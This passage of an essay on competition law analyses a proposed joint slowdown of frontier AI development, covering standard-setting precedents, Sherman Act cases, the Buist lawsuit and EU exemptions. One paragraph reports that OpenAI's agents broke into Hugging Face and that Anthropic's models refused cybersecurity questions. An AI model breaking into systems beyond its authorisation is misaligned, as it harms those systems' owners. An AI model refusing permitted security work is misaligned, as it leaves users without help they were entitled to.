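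The effect on mobile apps was much larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law led about a third of available apps to disappear and halved the arrival of new ones. The number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

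Companies that buy AI may behave as the websites did. A bank that has to justify its choice of model would find it easier to choose one that had passed the industry's common tests. A legal exemption from those tests could save smaller developers the audit fee, but it wouldn't make customers trust their unaudited models. Smaller labs already worry about this with the government's August framework for reviewing new models.

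### Safety codes turned against a competitor

A standard can also exclude a rival through its wording. According to a speech from the US competition agency, the FTC, most American antitrust cases on standard setting involve claims that firms misused quality or safety standards.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated this market for decades. In 1971 a smaller company, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from it with a device that included a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice chairman of the engineering society's subcommittee that interpreted the boiler safety code. He and the subcommittee's chairman drafted a letter asking whether a device with a delay met the code. The chairman then wrote the society's answer,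 condemning such devices, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

The code allowed a delay as long as the fuel stopped by the time the water reached a certain level, which a device mounted high enough could ensure. When Hydrolevel complained, the society admitted this, but customers stayed wary. Hydrolevel later sold everything, except its lawsuit, for salvage value. The society's own investigation had found that all its officials acted properly, and the truth came out only when the vice president testified to a Senate subcommittee.

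In *Allied Tube* (1988), a manufacturer of plastic tubing for electrical wires asked a fire protection association to approve its product in the National Electrical Code, which the association wrote and many state and local governments copy into law. The code already allowed steel tubing. There was some scientific reason to fear that burning plastic would give off toxic fumes in high-rise buildings. But according to the opinion on FindLaw, the steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic, rather than leaving the decision to the experts. Group leaders directed the recruits with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

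The jury found that the largest steel tubing maker had acted at least partly because it genuinely believed plastic was unsafe. It still found the company liable and awarded $3.8 million in damages, before the tripling required by law. The 1984 edition of the code allowed plastic tubing in buildings of fewer than three storeys, which addressed the danger in tall buildings without excluding the product from small ones.

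The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would face the same temptation, because the companies that write its tests will compete with companies that have to pass them. Suppose it required every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release. A company that runs its model only on its own computers can do this easily, but a publisher of open-weight models can't, because other people already have copies. The requirement might be reasonable for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but an unnecessary barrier for a model that writes advertisements.

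A standard can also favour one leader over another. For example, if the body made Anthropic's 14-day wait compulsory, any rival with a shorter wait would lose time.

### Keeping everyone in place

A limit on progress can protect a leading firm even if complying costs nothing. The next table gives invented capability scores for a leader that improves by 30% a year and a follower that starts behind but improves by 50% a year.

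| Rule | Today (leader / follower) | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 / 80 | 130 / 120 | 169 / 180 |
| No developer may improve by more than 20% a year | 100 / 80 | 120 / 96 | 144 / 115 |
| No developer may go above 130 | 100 / 80 | 130 / 120 | 130 / 130 |

Without a limit, the follower overtakes the leader in the second year. A cap on the yearly rate of improvement keeps the follower a fifth behind for as long as the cap lasts. A ceiling lets the follower catch up but not overtake. This is bad for the leader, but the follower would still do better under open competition.

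A compulsory wait between model generations could hurt a fast follower more than the leader. If a follower builds a new model every four months and the leader every six, a 60-day wait slows the follower to about two thirds of its old pace and the leader to about three quarters. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would have this effect if it applied to every developer, not just those at the frontier.

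Leadership in digital markets has often changed hands quickly. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, gives the example of Nokia and BlackBerry, which seemed unbeatable in mobile phones until the iPhone and Android phones arrived. Barnett was arguing against intervention by competition authorities, but the same history is a reason to be wary of industry agreements that would prevent such upsets. The iPhone beat the BlackBerry by being a different sort of product. A newcomer could still win with a better design under a cap on computing power, but not under a cap on capability.

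### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics have accused AI companies, and Anthropic above all, of seeking this kind of protection. The investor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, calls Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture", by which he means that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily follow. Kahn reports that Sacks expects a regulator to become "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, with companies waiting in line for their models to be approved.

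In *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, argues that mandatory testing would push smaller open-weight developers out of the market, that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complex rules, and that chip export controls also benefit Anthropic. Miller compares this to letting drug companies design the approval process for generic versions of their own drugs.

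The American Conservative's "AI cartel" charge goes further, since it concerns cooperation among the leaders as well as rules for everyone else. The magazine compares Amodei's plan with a Great Depression proposal by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, for trade associations that would keep prices high. Swope's plan applied only to firms with at least 50 employees, and the magazine sees the same pattern in rules that apply only at the AI frontier.

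None of these critics has shown that Anthropic's safety concerns are a pretext. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* calls the accusation "a charge, not a proven motive". Some opponents of tight control also have money at stake. Nvidia, which backed a public letter in favour of open-weight models in July, sells chips and gains if more companies run their own models.

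Firms' motives are also a poor guide to a rule's effects. The cement makers' trade association opposed the emission rules that came with the 1990 law, yet Ryan's results suggest that large established producers gained from the law. A safety rule that keeps newcomers out harms customers just as much when the firms behind it sincerely want safety.

### Rules that apply only at the frontier

In August the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei replied in a post that whether regulation protects big companies or restrains them depends on its content. According to Kahn, Amodei said Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a certain level. The June testing plan that Amodei describes in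 *Policy on the AI Exponential* covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It deals with four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

A threshold based on revenue or computing power is a good answer to Miller's point about the ten-person start-up, because such a company isn't training frontier models and would be exempt. A ceiling on capability would also restrict the leaders first, while companies below it could keep improving.

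The reply is weaker for the company just behind the leaders, which is the one most likely to challenge them. If a threshold stays fixed while the industry grows, it soon covers companies that were far below it at first. If training costs grow at the rate Epoch AI estimates, a developer that spends a tenth as much as the leaders today would match their current spending in about 22 months. Unless the law had raised the threshold by then, the developer would have to pay for the same audits with much less revenue. Some developers might deliberately stay below the threshold and so not challenge the leaders.

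Revenue thresholds avoid part of this problem because they account for what a company can afford. But a small company can still build a dangerous model, so a threshold that does more to protect competition may leave more risk uncovered.

In Amodei's defence, Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they have to follow many rules that big chains probably find easier to follow. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. A market with thousands of sellers can also lose a few without much effect on prices, whereas Ryan found that adding or removing one seller mattered in a market of four.

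### Open-weight and Chinese rivals

Even if safety limits kept new American labs from challenging the leaders, outside rivals might still put competitive pressure on them. The main candidates are Chinese developers, which offer cheap open-weight models such as Kimi K3, GLM and DeepSeek. Amazon, which did not sign the Accord, and Mistral in France also release open-weight models, so customers who distrust Chinese software have alternatives.

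American companies have begun to use the Chinese models, sometimes for work that the leading American models refuse. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM to work out what they had done. According to The American Conservative, it could not use Anthropic's models because their safeguards blocked questions about cybersecurity. If the leading developers agreed to restrict more uses, they would send more such customers to developers outside the agreement.

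Price competition from outsiders is weaker than one might expect, because most customers have stayed with closed models despite the outsiders' lower prices. According to Kahn, Amodei also argues that open models only partly prevent the concentration of economic power, because someone still has to pay for the computing power to run them. A company that switches to an open-weight model may well rent that power from Google or Amazon.

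At the frontier, the time outsiders need to catch up matters more than their prices. A one-year pause would probably let Chinese developers close the gap if they kept up their pace, but they may not be able to. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of copying Claude. If outsiders improve partly by learning from the leaders' newest models, a pause at the frontier would slow them too, and the last part of the gap would be the hardest to close.

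Rivals outside the agreement probably keep prices down for routine work, but it is uncertain how much they would protect customers who need the newest models, even during a long pause.

### Why the leaders may want to restrict outsiders

An agreement among leading firms gives them a new reason to worry about firms outside it. In the earlier example of two firms that each agree to sell no more than 25 units, one outside rival halves their profits, so they would gain a great deal by bringing the rival under the cap or keeping it out of the market.

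A company that cared only about preventing a catastrophe would want the limit to cover outsiders, and so would a company that cared only about profit. If the leaders hold back a dangerous model and an outsider releases an equally dangerous one six months later, the leaders have lost their position and delayed the danger by six months. The Next Web quotes the economist Christian Catalini asking why China would wait if the American labs paced themselves.

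The security arguments for restricting outsiders are serious. A developer can't monitor how people use a downloaded model, or take it back if someone misuses it. In his June essay, Amodei notes that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biological weapons. He also argues, in discussing China, that AI may become the main source of military power, so that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He warns that AI could make repression by authoritarian governments permanent, and therefore calls for democracies to share advanced chips with one another and deny them to adversaries.

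Amodei has also said that rules should leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks. Regulators could do this by testing each powerful open-weight model for specific dangers and blocking only those that fail. Chip controls are much less precise because they hold back Chinese translation services as well as Chinese cyberweapons, which makes sense only if any Chinese progress in AI is a military threat.

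Restrictions can also backfire. Miller argues that American chip controls led Beijing to spend billions on its own chip industry, which created a stronger competitor, somewhat as the 1986 chip agreement helped Samsung. Tight limits on open-weight models could weaken defenders as well as attackers, since Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model to investigate the July break-in.

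## How competition law treats a joint slowdown

An agreement between competitors can break US law before it raises prices or keeps out a rival. Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A joint slowdown by AI developers could be hard to defend because it limits what competitors offer their customers, and the Supreme Court has refused to accept public danger as a justification for such limits.

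### What a plaintiff has to prove

The plaintiff must first prove an agreement. Companies that slow down independently do not break Section 1, even if each expects the others to do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused local telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that the case could not go ahead because each company had its own reasons to stay out and the customers had offered no facts suggesting an agreement.

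But companies can agree without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking each to make other cinemas charge at least 25 cents for its films. The letter named all eight, so each distributor knew that its rivals had received it. The distributors went along, and the Court held that accepting an invitation to act together was enough to establish an agreement. An AI executive's public appeal to rivals could be such an invitation.

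The plaintiff must also show a restraint. Holland & Knight writes that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on the quantity, quality or pace of production. The court then chooses between two tests. Under the per se rule, it condemns the agreement without asking what effects it had or why the companies made it. Courts reserve this rule for practices that nearly always harm competition, such as price-fixing. Felstead gives the example of two labs that agree on a minimum price for their safest models in order to pay for safety research. A court could condemn the agreement under the per se rule however well the labs spent the money.

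Courts decide most US antitrust cases under the rule of reason, which has three main steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for example by delaying better products in a market where the companies have power.
2. The companies show that it also helped competition, for example by making possible a product that none of them could have offered alone.
3. The plaintiff shows that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

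A pacing agreement that passed the first two steps could still fail at the third if joint testing would have made the models just as safe without a common delay. But under this test the companies could at least explain why they agreed to the delay, so which test applies may well decide the case.

### Why a safety defence failed in 1978

Courts usually apply the per se rule to agreements to limit output because these agreements work like price-fixing. In the earlier example, the two firms agreed to sell no more than 25 units each and got nearly the whole monopoly profit without discussing a price.

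In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court described limits on price and output as typical of what the Sherman Act was meant to prohibit. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs much of American college sport, had capped the number of football games that colleges could televise. The Court did not apply the per se rule, because teams can't play one another without agreeing on some rules. It still struck down the cap, because the cap raised prices and reduced the number of televised games, and college football didn't need it.

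The Court had rejected a safety argument six years earlier, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that if engineers competed on price, they would cut corners and endanger the public. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", a passage quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so judges could not consider whether it harmed the public in one profession. The justices pointed out that badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also do serious harm, and that this was no reason to let their makers stop competing.

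Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers than to engineers, because the risks of AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the developers. Those people can't protect themselves by choosing a more careful developer, as an engineer's client can by choosing a more careful engineer. But in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court was willing to assume that price competition sometimes made buildings less safe, and it still ruled against the society. A larger danger doesn't obviously change that reasoning.

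The Court has applied it since. In 1986 it ruled against Indiana dentists who had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, arguing that insurers might use them to refuse to cover treatment that patients needed. In 1990 it applied the per se rule to lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to take on poor defendants until the city raised their pay, although better pay might have given those defendants better lawyers.

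### The room that later cases leave

Competition law treats a restraint more leniently if it is ancillary, meaning that it supports a legitimate deal and is reasonably necessary to it. Someone who sells a bakery can promise not to open another across the street, because otherwise nobody would pay much for the business. Two AI developers that built a safety test together might similarly defend a promise not to release their models until they had run it.

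David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. Suppose an industry sells 100 units a year and has a 10% chance of an accident that would shut it down next year. It can expect to sell 190 units over the two years. If a pause reduces this year's sales by 5 units but lowers the chance of an accident to 3%, expected sales rise to 192. The argument expresses the benefit of safety as output, which competition law can count, but a judge would have to accept the 10% and 3% estimates, and nobody knows how to measure either risk for AI.

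A general slowdown is also not ancillary to any joint project. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told Clubic that the labs had limited their options by how they described their plans. They could have talked about developing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a consequence. Holland & Knight likewise expects a court to look more favorably on companies that invest jointly in safety research and set their own timetables. This is good advice for companies that really do set their own timetables, but calling an agreed date a protocol won't help much.

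US courts have occasionally considered social justifications for agreements between competitors. In 1993 a federal appeals court reviewed an agreement among Ivy League universities and MIT on how much financial aid to offer students admitted to more than one of them. The court told the trial judge to look more carefully at the claim that the agreement opened places to poorer students, partly because this would give students more choice. AI developers could similarly argue that customers who now avoid AI would buy it if they trusted it more. But in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court refused to accept social aims as an excuse for restraints on college athletes' benefits, and said that requests for such exemptions should go to Congress. European law is more open to social justifications.

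*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a professional body like the American Medical Association could set the limit instead of the companies, by forbidding its members to build unsafe AI. Such a rule might qualify for the more lenient rule of reason if it corrected a market failure and did not directly affect prices or output. The second condition would be hard to meet, because a ban that stopped every qualified engineer from training a certain kind of model would also stop companies from building it. The paper claims only that there is a respectable argument for applying the rule of reason, and the ban might still fail that test.

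### Four ways to pause

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for a joint pause. The pause begins when a frontier model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to develop a biological weapon. The developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, limits access to similar models already on sale, and holds back related research. Other developers do the same when they learn of the failure. They all resume once they understand the problem and have adequate safeguards in place. Customers could lose access to a model they already use because another company's model failed a test.

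In the first version of the plan, each developer decides on its own whether to pause, under public pressure but without promising anything. Felstead sees little legal risk here because there is no agreement. But a commitment that one company makes alone can lead to an agreement. OpenAI's charter includes a promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but it needs the rival's consent to assist it. Felstead thinks the two companies could then have an illegal agreement to restrict output, depending on its details.

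In the second version, the developers sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to tell one another about failures, and to pause until the models meet certain safety thresholds. This version carries the most legal risk, because competitors promise one another in writing to supply less. A court could condemn it under the per se rule without considering how dangerous the models were.

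In the third version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests all their models and tells every developer to pause if any model fails. Alaga and Schuett suggest that using a third party could avoid some antitrust problems. Felstead agrees that this version would be easier to defend, especially if the auditor were independent and the tests left no room for discretion. But one company's failed test would still stop the others' output.

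Separate contracts may not help much either, if each company signs only because the others do. In the 1990s Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers, one at a time, not to sell certain toys to discount warehouse clubs, and assured each that its rivals were doing the same. An appeals court ruled in 2000 that the toy makers had in effect agreed with one another. An auditor who passed assurances between AI developers could play the same role as Toys "R" Us.

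The fourth version is a law that requires developers to test their models and to pause if the models fail. Companies that pause to obey such a law aren't conspiring, so they would not violate the Sherman Act, even though customers would wait just as long as under a contract to pause.

Felstead points out that the measures that make a pause work also help a plaintiff prove an agreement. To trust one another, developers have to make firm commitments, report their failures, let someone check on them and accept a penalty for breaking their word. The first version avoids this problem but may achieve little. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months, and no lab did.

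Developers who want the public to trust a pause have to publish much of their agreement, so they cannot rely on secrecy, as a price cartel might, and need the agreement itself to be lawful. Anthropic's conditional offer to pause is not an agreement on its own, but it could become part of one if a rival accepted.

### Buist v. Anthropic

The first court test began on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*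 (2026), they are asking for a jury trial, triple damages and an injunction.

The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake. They argue, following *Professional Engineers*, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

The plaintiffs in this case argue that the companies made their agreement in public. Unusually, they rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails, secret witnesses or minutes of meetings. The table sets out the main statements and adds the replies the companies could make.

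| Date in 2026 | Public statement | Use in the lawsuit | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | AI employees write of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" | Coordination began months before September | They asked a government to act and no company to slow down |
| 12 September | Amodei proposes limits on the pace of progress | The offer | He asked for government help and a narrow waiver |
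| 12 September | Altman, Musk and Hassabis agree with him | The acceptance | They endorsed an aim without fixing any limit |
| 14 September | Altman says OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption | OpenAI knew the legal risk and went ahead | He was talking about confidence in safety, not a delay |
| 15 September | OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirms several weeks of work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Confirmation of the agreement | Companies can work on safety standards without slowing down |

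Lehane's statement is probably the most useful to the plaintiffs, because it shows that three of the companies were in direct contact. The replies of 12 September are weaker evidence than they first appear. Only Altman made a firm promise in them, and it was about evaluators. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller (2026) writes that the other leaders endorsed "variations" of Amodei's proposal. None of the statements gives a date, a cap or a length of delay, so if the companies did agree to slow down, it is hard to say what would have breached the agreement.

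Public statements can still support an antitrust case. In 2015 passengers began suing the four largest US airlines, alleging that they had agreed to limit the number of seats they offered and relying partly on executives' public praise of "capacity discipline". A judge let the case go ahead in 2016, and two of the airlines later settled for a total of $60 million. But the passengers could also point to years in which the airlines had held back seats, whereas the AI subscribers sued within a week, when the companies had had little time to hold anything back.

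This also makes it hard to prove a loss. The subscribers say that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. An agreement can be illegal before anyone acts on it, but customers seeking damages must show that it caused them a loss, and those seeking an injunction must show that it threatens to. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* noted in November that Anthropic was still developing increasingly advanced systems. The plaintiffs could cite delays at individual companies, such as Anthropic's decision to delay a training phase by at least six weeks, but they would have to show that the company did so because of the agreement and not for its own reasons.

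If customers did prove a loss, the damages could be large. Suppose a three-month delay makes a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 a month less to each of 10 million subscribers. Their total loss is $60 million, which the court would triple to $180 million. Under US antitrust law, each member of a conspiracy can be liable for the whole amount, including the losses of its rivals' customers.

SpaceXAI tried to leave the joint case and have a private arbitrator, rather than a court, decide the claims against it. Koenig (2026) reported on 27 October in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that the plaintiffs had asked the judge not to allow this. Arbitration clauses often make customers bring their claims one at a time. The Supreme Court decided in *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013) that such clauses are enforceable even if proving an antitrust claim costs more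 than a customer could win, as it would if a customer had to hire an economist to recover $6.

On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case against the other companies. The decision doesn't establish that the companies had an agreement or that subscribers lost anything by it.

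Even if the subscribers lose, the Federal Trade Commission could act against the companies over their public statements. It has a separate power over unfair methods of competition, which it has used against companies that invited a rival to collude and got no answer. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, over remarks on a call with investors. Private plaintiffs can't use this power, so it wouldn't help the Buist subscribers.

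### Whether government involvement protects the companies

In November four nonprofit groups sued to have a California court stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide. If the court ordered this, the companies could obey without conspiring, much as they could under a mandatory pause.

Encouragement from officials gives companies much less protection from competition law than an order does. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices from falling, and argued that federal officials had known about it and approved. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. Congress had created a procedure for approving such plans, and the companies had not used it.

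Voluntary limits on steel exports raised the question again. The US State Department wanted to keep Congress from imposing import quotas, and in 1968 Japanese and European steelmakers sent it letters promising to limit their exports to the United States. They renewed the promises in 1972. Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, sued State Department officials and the steelmakers. It argued that the steelmakers had conspired to restrain trade and that the officials had no power to arrange the limits.

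Consumers Union dropped the antitrust claim before the ruling. The trial judge still said in 1973 that the president could ask foreign companies to limit their exports but could not exempt them from the antitrust laws. In October 1974, in *Consumers Union v. Kissinger*, an appeals court ruled for the officials, agreeing that the president could seek the promises. It set aside the judge's statement on antitrust because that claim was no longer part of the case, so the steelmakers still didn't know whether their promises were legal.

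Congress protected companies from antitrust liability for steel limits they had accepted at the State Department's request through the Trade Act of 1974, which became law in January 1975. This protection applied only if the limits ended by 1 January 1975. The act also let the president negotiate future limits with other countries after the US International Trade Commission found that imports were seriously harming an industry.

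This partly explains how the limits on Japanese car exports were arranged. The Commission had refused to make such a finding for cars in 1980, so the new procedure was not available. In 1981 the US attorney general instead told Japan's ambassador that car makers would not violate American antitrust law if they obeyed export limits imposed by their own government. The Japanese government then set the limit and divided it among the companies. The car makers would have had a much weaker defence if they had divided it among themselves.

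The White House Accord gives the AI companies less protection than either arrangement. President Trump's signature cannot exempt them from a law that Congress passed, and the text, which he calls only "morally binding," does not compel them to do anything. He also signed it eleven days after the Buist plaintiffs sued, so his signature can hardly excuse an agreement made before the lawsuit. Congress has not forgiven AI developers after the fact, as it did the steelmakers.

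So far, though, little in the Accord violates competition law. The danger is that the companies could use its regular meetings to agree to hold back their next models until, say, June. Federal officials who had encouraged the meetings might be reluctant to sue over such an agreement, but state attorneys general and subscribers still could.

The 30-day government review from August seems safer if each company deals with the government separately. It would become riskier if the companies promised one another to use the full 30 days.

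Companies are much freer to lobby together for a law. Since *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who jointly petition the government, even if they hope to hurt their rivals. The Buist plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei's November proposal for compulsory rules is therefore legally safer than the joint limits he suggested in September.

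The protection for lobbying does not cover every private rule that a government might later adopt. The steel tubing maker in *Allied Tube* argued that it had been trying to influence the states that copy the electrical code into law. The Court rejected this defense because the company had packed the meeting of a private association whose members had business interests. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning is also private, so the companies would probably have to defend its limits under ordinary antitrust law, even if they hoped Congress would one day make them compulsory.

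## Whether safety gains can outweigh lost competition

US courts refuse to weigh public safety against lost competition, but Congress would have to do so before it exempted a joint slowdown from antitrust law. European authorities have made similar comparisons in cases about washing machines, coal plants and chicken, and ruled against the companies in two of the three. El Financiero reports that the British academic Grant Murray sees those cases as a preview of the argument over AI safety.

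### When a slowdown is worth its price

Competition works less well when a product endangers people who neither buy nor sell it. A developer that releases a model three months early keeps the extra sales, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on others. Each developer may therefore move faster than is best for everyone, and a joint slowdown could leave society better off even though customers pay more. It does so if

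(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Here p₀ is the chance of a disaster without the slowdown, p₁ is the chance with it, L is the harm a disaster would do, and C is the value customers lose by waiting.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a three-month delay costs customers $40 billion, of which $30 billion is higher bills and $10 billion comes from work they would have given to AI at a lower price. Suppose also that a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, roughly a third of what the United States produces in a year. The delay would then have to cut the chance of disaster by more than 0.4 percentage points for the expected damage it prevents to exceed its cost.

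| Chance of disaster without the delay | Chance with the delay | Expected harm avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | $100 billion | $60 billion |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | $10 billion | −$30 billion |
| 2% | 1.9% | $10 billion | −$30 billion |
| 2% | 2.1% | −$10 billion | −$50 billion |

Halving the risk outweighs the lost competition if the risk starts at 2% but not if it starts at 0.2%, and experts' estimates of AI risk differ by much more than a factor of ten. In the third row, the developers spend most of the three months on something other than safety.

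A delay can even raise the risk, as in the last row, because people spend longer exposed to models that are already dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates this danger from the danger of training new models. In Gan's model, each extra month of safety research cuts the danger still ahead by about 8%, but it also adds a month of exposure. If researchers learn nothing in that month, the delay only adds exposure. The 8% is an assumption about how fast safety research works, based on fitting the model to a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

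The inequality overstates society's loss because some of the $30 billion goes to developers as profit. If that profit were $10 billion, society would lose $30 billion in all, and the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than 0.3 points. But C also leaves out people who buy no AI but would be harmed by the delay, such as patients who need a drug that AI could help discover. Amodei writes that he joined the AI field to speed up that kind of work.

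If L includes human extinction, almost any cut in risk justifies almost any delay. The inequality is then no longer useful for choosing between agreements, because a ten-year pause, or a pause with price-fixing added, would satisfy it as easily as a three-month pause. An authority would also have to ask whether the companies could get the same safety with less damage to competition.

### Who has to benefit

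European law asks that question, along with three others. Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition but exempts those that meet four conditions. The companies have to prove all four, which ACM's *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt*, a 2013 paper by the Dutch competition authority, sets out:

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
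2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. The agreement contains no restriction that it could do without.
4. It does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

A slowdown that passes the inequality could still fail the second condition. *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?* (Schinkel and Spiegel, 2017) explains that the Dutch authority took this condition to mean that customers in the affected market must not end up worse off. In the first row of the table, the delay avoids $100 billion of expected harm, or $12.50 per person if spread evenly over eight billion people. If 100 million paying customers bear the $40 billion cost, each loses $400, far more than the $12.50 they gain, even though society as a whole gains $60 billion.

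### Washing machines

In 1997 Europe's washing-machine makers agreed to stop making and importing most models in the four least efficient energy classes. These models made up 10 to 11% of sales, and companies with about 95% of the market eventually joined. The European Commission allowed the agreement, although its *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000) found that the agreement restricted competition by taking cheaper machines off the market and guaranteeing makers of efficient machines that their rivals would not offer the cheaper ones.

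Improving a machine to meet the standard cost its maker €6 to €60. Buyers would recover the extra purchase cost through lower electricity bills in 9 to 40 months, and a machine lasted 12 years on average. The Commission valued the pollution avoided at €41 to €61 per tonne of carbon dioxide and concluded that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra purchase cost. It wrote that these benefits would have given consumers a fair share even if the buyers had saved nothing.

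AI developers would want an authority to read the second condition this way. But Schinkel and Spiegel report that the Commission extended the exemption to dishwashers and water heaters in 2001 and had allowed no further agreements on such grounds by the time they wrote.

The Commission also considered gentler measures. It thought an information campaign would achieve too little, because shoppers ignore pollution they don't pay for. An industry-wide target might fail because big retailers could concentrate their orders on the cheap machines. Under the exemption, which expired at the end of 2001, the makers could still compete on price, brand and technical features.

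This agreement removed the worst products and left every company free to make better ones. A rule against releasing models before they pass certain safety tests would be similar. A cap on capability would instead remove the best products, and customers would not be compensated with savings like the lower electricity bills from this agreement.

### Coal plants

In 2013 Dutch energy companies planned to close five coal plants built in the 1980s, about 10% of the country's generating capacity, as part of a national energy agreement. ACM expected this to raise the wholesale price of electricity by 0.9% and cost users €75 million a year from 2016 to 2021, after which the plants would have closed anyway.

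ACM then priced the cleaner air:

- 1,500 tonnes less nitrogen oxides a year, at €9.40 a kilogram
- 2,000 tonnes less sulphur dioxide, at €5.40 a kilogram
- 100 tonnes less fine particles, at €44.30 a kilogram

This came to about €30 million a year, well short of the cost, so ACM advised that the plan probably broke the law.

The closures would also have cut carbon dioxide by 4.7 million tonnes a year. ACM gave this practically no value because the EU caps total emissions and lets companies trade permits, so other companies would have used the permits the coal plants no longer needed. If ACM had valued the carbon at even €10 a tonne, the benefits would have slightly exceeded the costs. At the values the Commission had used for washing machines, the benefits would have been about three or more times the costs.

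A joint limit on AI could fail for the same reason. If an outside rival released an equally dangerous model without delay, p₁ would be no lower than p₀.

The energy companies argued that they would invest in offshore wind only if the closures went ahead. ACM refused to count this investment as a benefit because it did not follow directly from the agreement. An authority that took the same view would probably give AI developers no credit for safety research they merely promised to do during a slowdown.

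ACM also counted uncertainty in the estimates against the companies, since they had to prove their case. Proving a case would be harder for AI developers than it was for the energy companies, because economists have standard prices for a kilogram of sulphur dioxide but nobody has one for a month of AI safety research.

In *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*, ACM told critics that it had not done a full social cost-benefit analysis and took no view on whether closing the plants was desirable.

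### Chicken

Dutch supermarkets, farmers and meat processors made an agreement, called "Chicken of Tomorrow", to improve conditions for chickens. The birds would live 45 days instead of 40, with 19 to a square metre instead of 21. The supermarkets, which sold 95% of the country's chicken, would stop selling the ordinary kind.
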